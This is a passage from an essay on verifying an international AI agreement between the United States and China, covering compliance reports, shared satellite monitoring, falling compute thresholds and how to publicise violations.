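China has no equivalent of the American law that requires the president to report to Congress, so it might publish reports only as long as its leadership found them useful. Writing a duty to publish into the agreement would help, because anyone could see that a report was missing without needing intelligence to prove the breach. If Beijing still published nothing, other countries would have America's judgment of China's compliance, but only America's own account of American compliance. That would give little assurance to governments that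 worry mainly about American AI, and the outside body would matter more to them than the reports.

Both parties may also prefer to stay silent about violations, for example to save a wider trade deal. If they had to report on each obligation, they would at least have to write something false to hide a violation, and more people could then expose it. Other countries could also pay for some independent monitoring. If ten governments split the price of a yearly satellite search of the most likely regions, they could find the largest undeclared sites even if the parties never mentioned them. They could not find undeclared training runs or weapons this way, so the parties' silence would remain a problem there. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has urged US intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring AI computing without the other side's help, but other countries would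 benefit only if the United States shared what it learned.

AI may develop too quickly for any report to keep up. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year, so inspectors must watch for ever smaller sites. If the smallest dangerous site had 100,000 H100-equivalents when the parties signed, it would have about 11,000 two years later, close to the limit of what satellites can find. A single invention can also cause a sudden drop. By one estimate cited in the proposal, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

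Frequent reports would help with ordinary delay but not with limits that become outdated. Baker and colleagues accept that rules on a fixed amount of computing or a fixed level of ability probably cannot hold indefinitely, and suggest using verification to watch the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences. A compliance report could state each year what the agreed limit still prevented, so that nobody mistook compliance with an outdated limit for safety. The alternative is to restrict AI research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, including methods for finding secret projects. But research takes up far less space than data centres, so third states could check even less.

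Finally, publicity can make a dispute harder to resolve, because a government that might have quietly declared the smelter may defend it once the accusation is public. Publicizing a violation may also weaken the rule, as Carnegie and Carson argue. But private pressure alone left other countries uninformed about the Soviet biological weapons programme.

A time limit could combine private complaint with publication. The accuser would raise the smelter privately, then have to publish after 90 days, whatever the reply. If the other party declared the site and admitted inspectors within that time, the entry would record the violation, its correction and the dates of both. The parties could still use the 90 days to trade one breach for another, as Soviet officials hoped to do with the disputed radars, but they would have to publish both breaches at the end.
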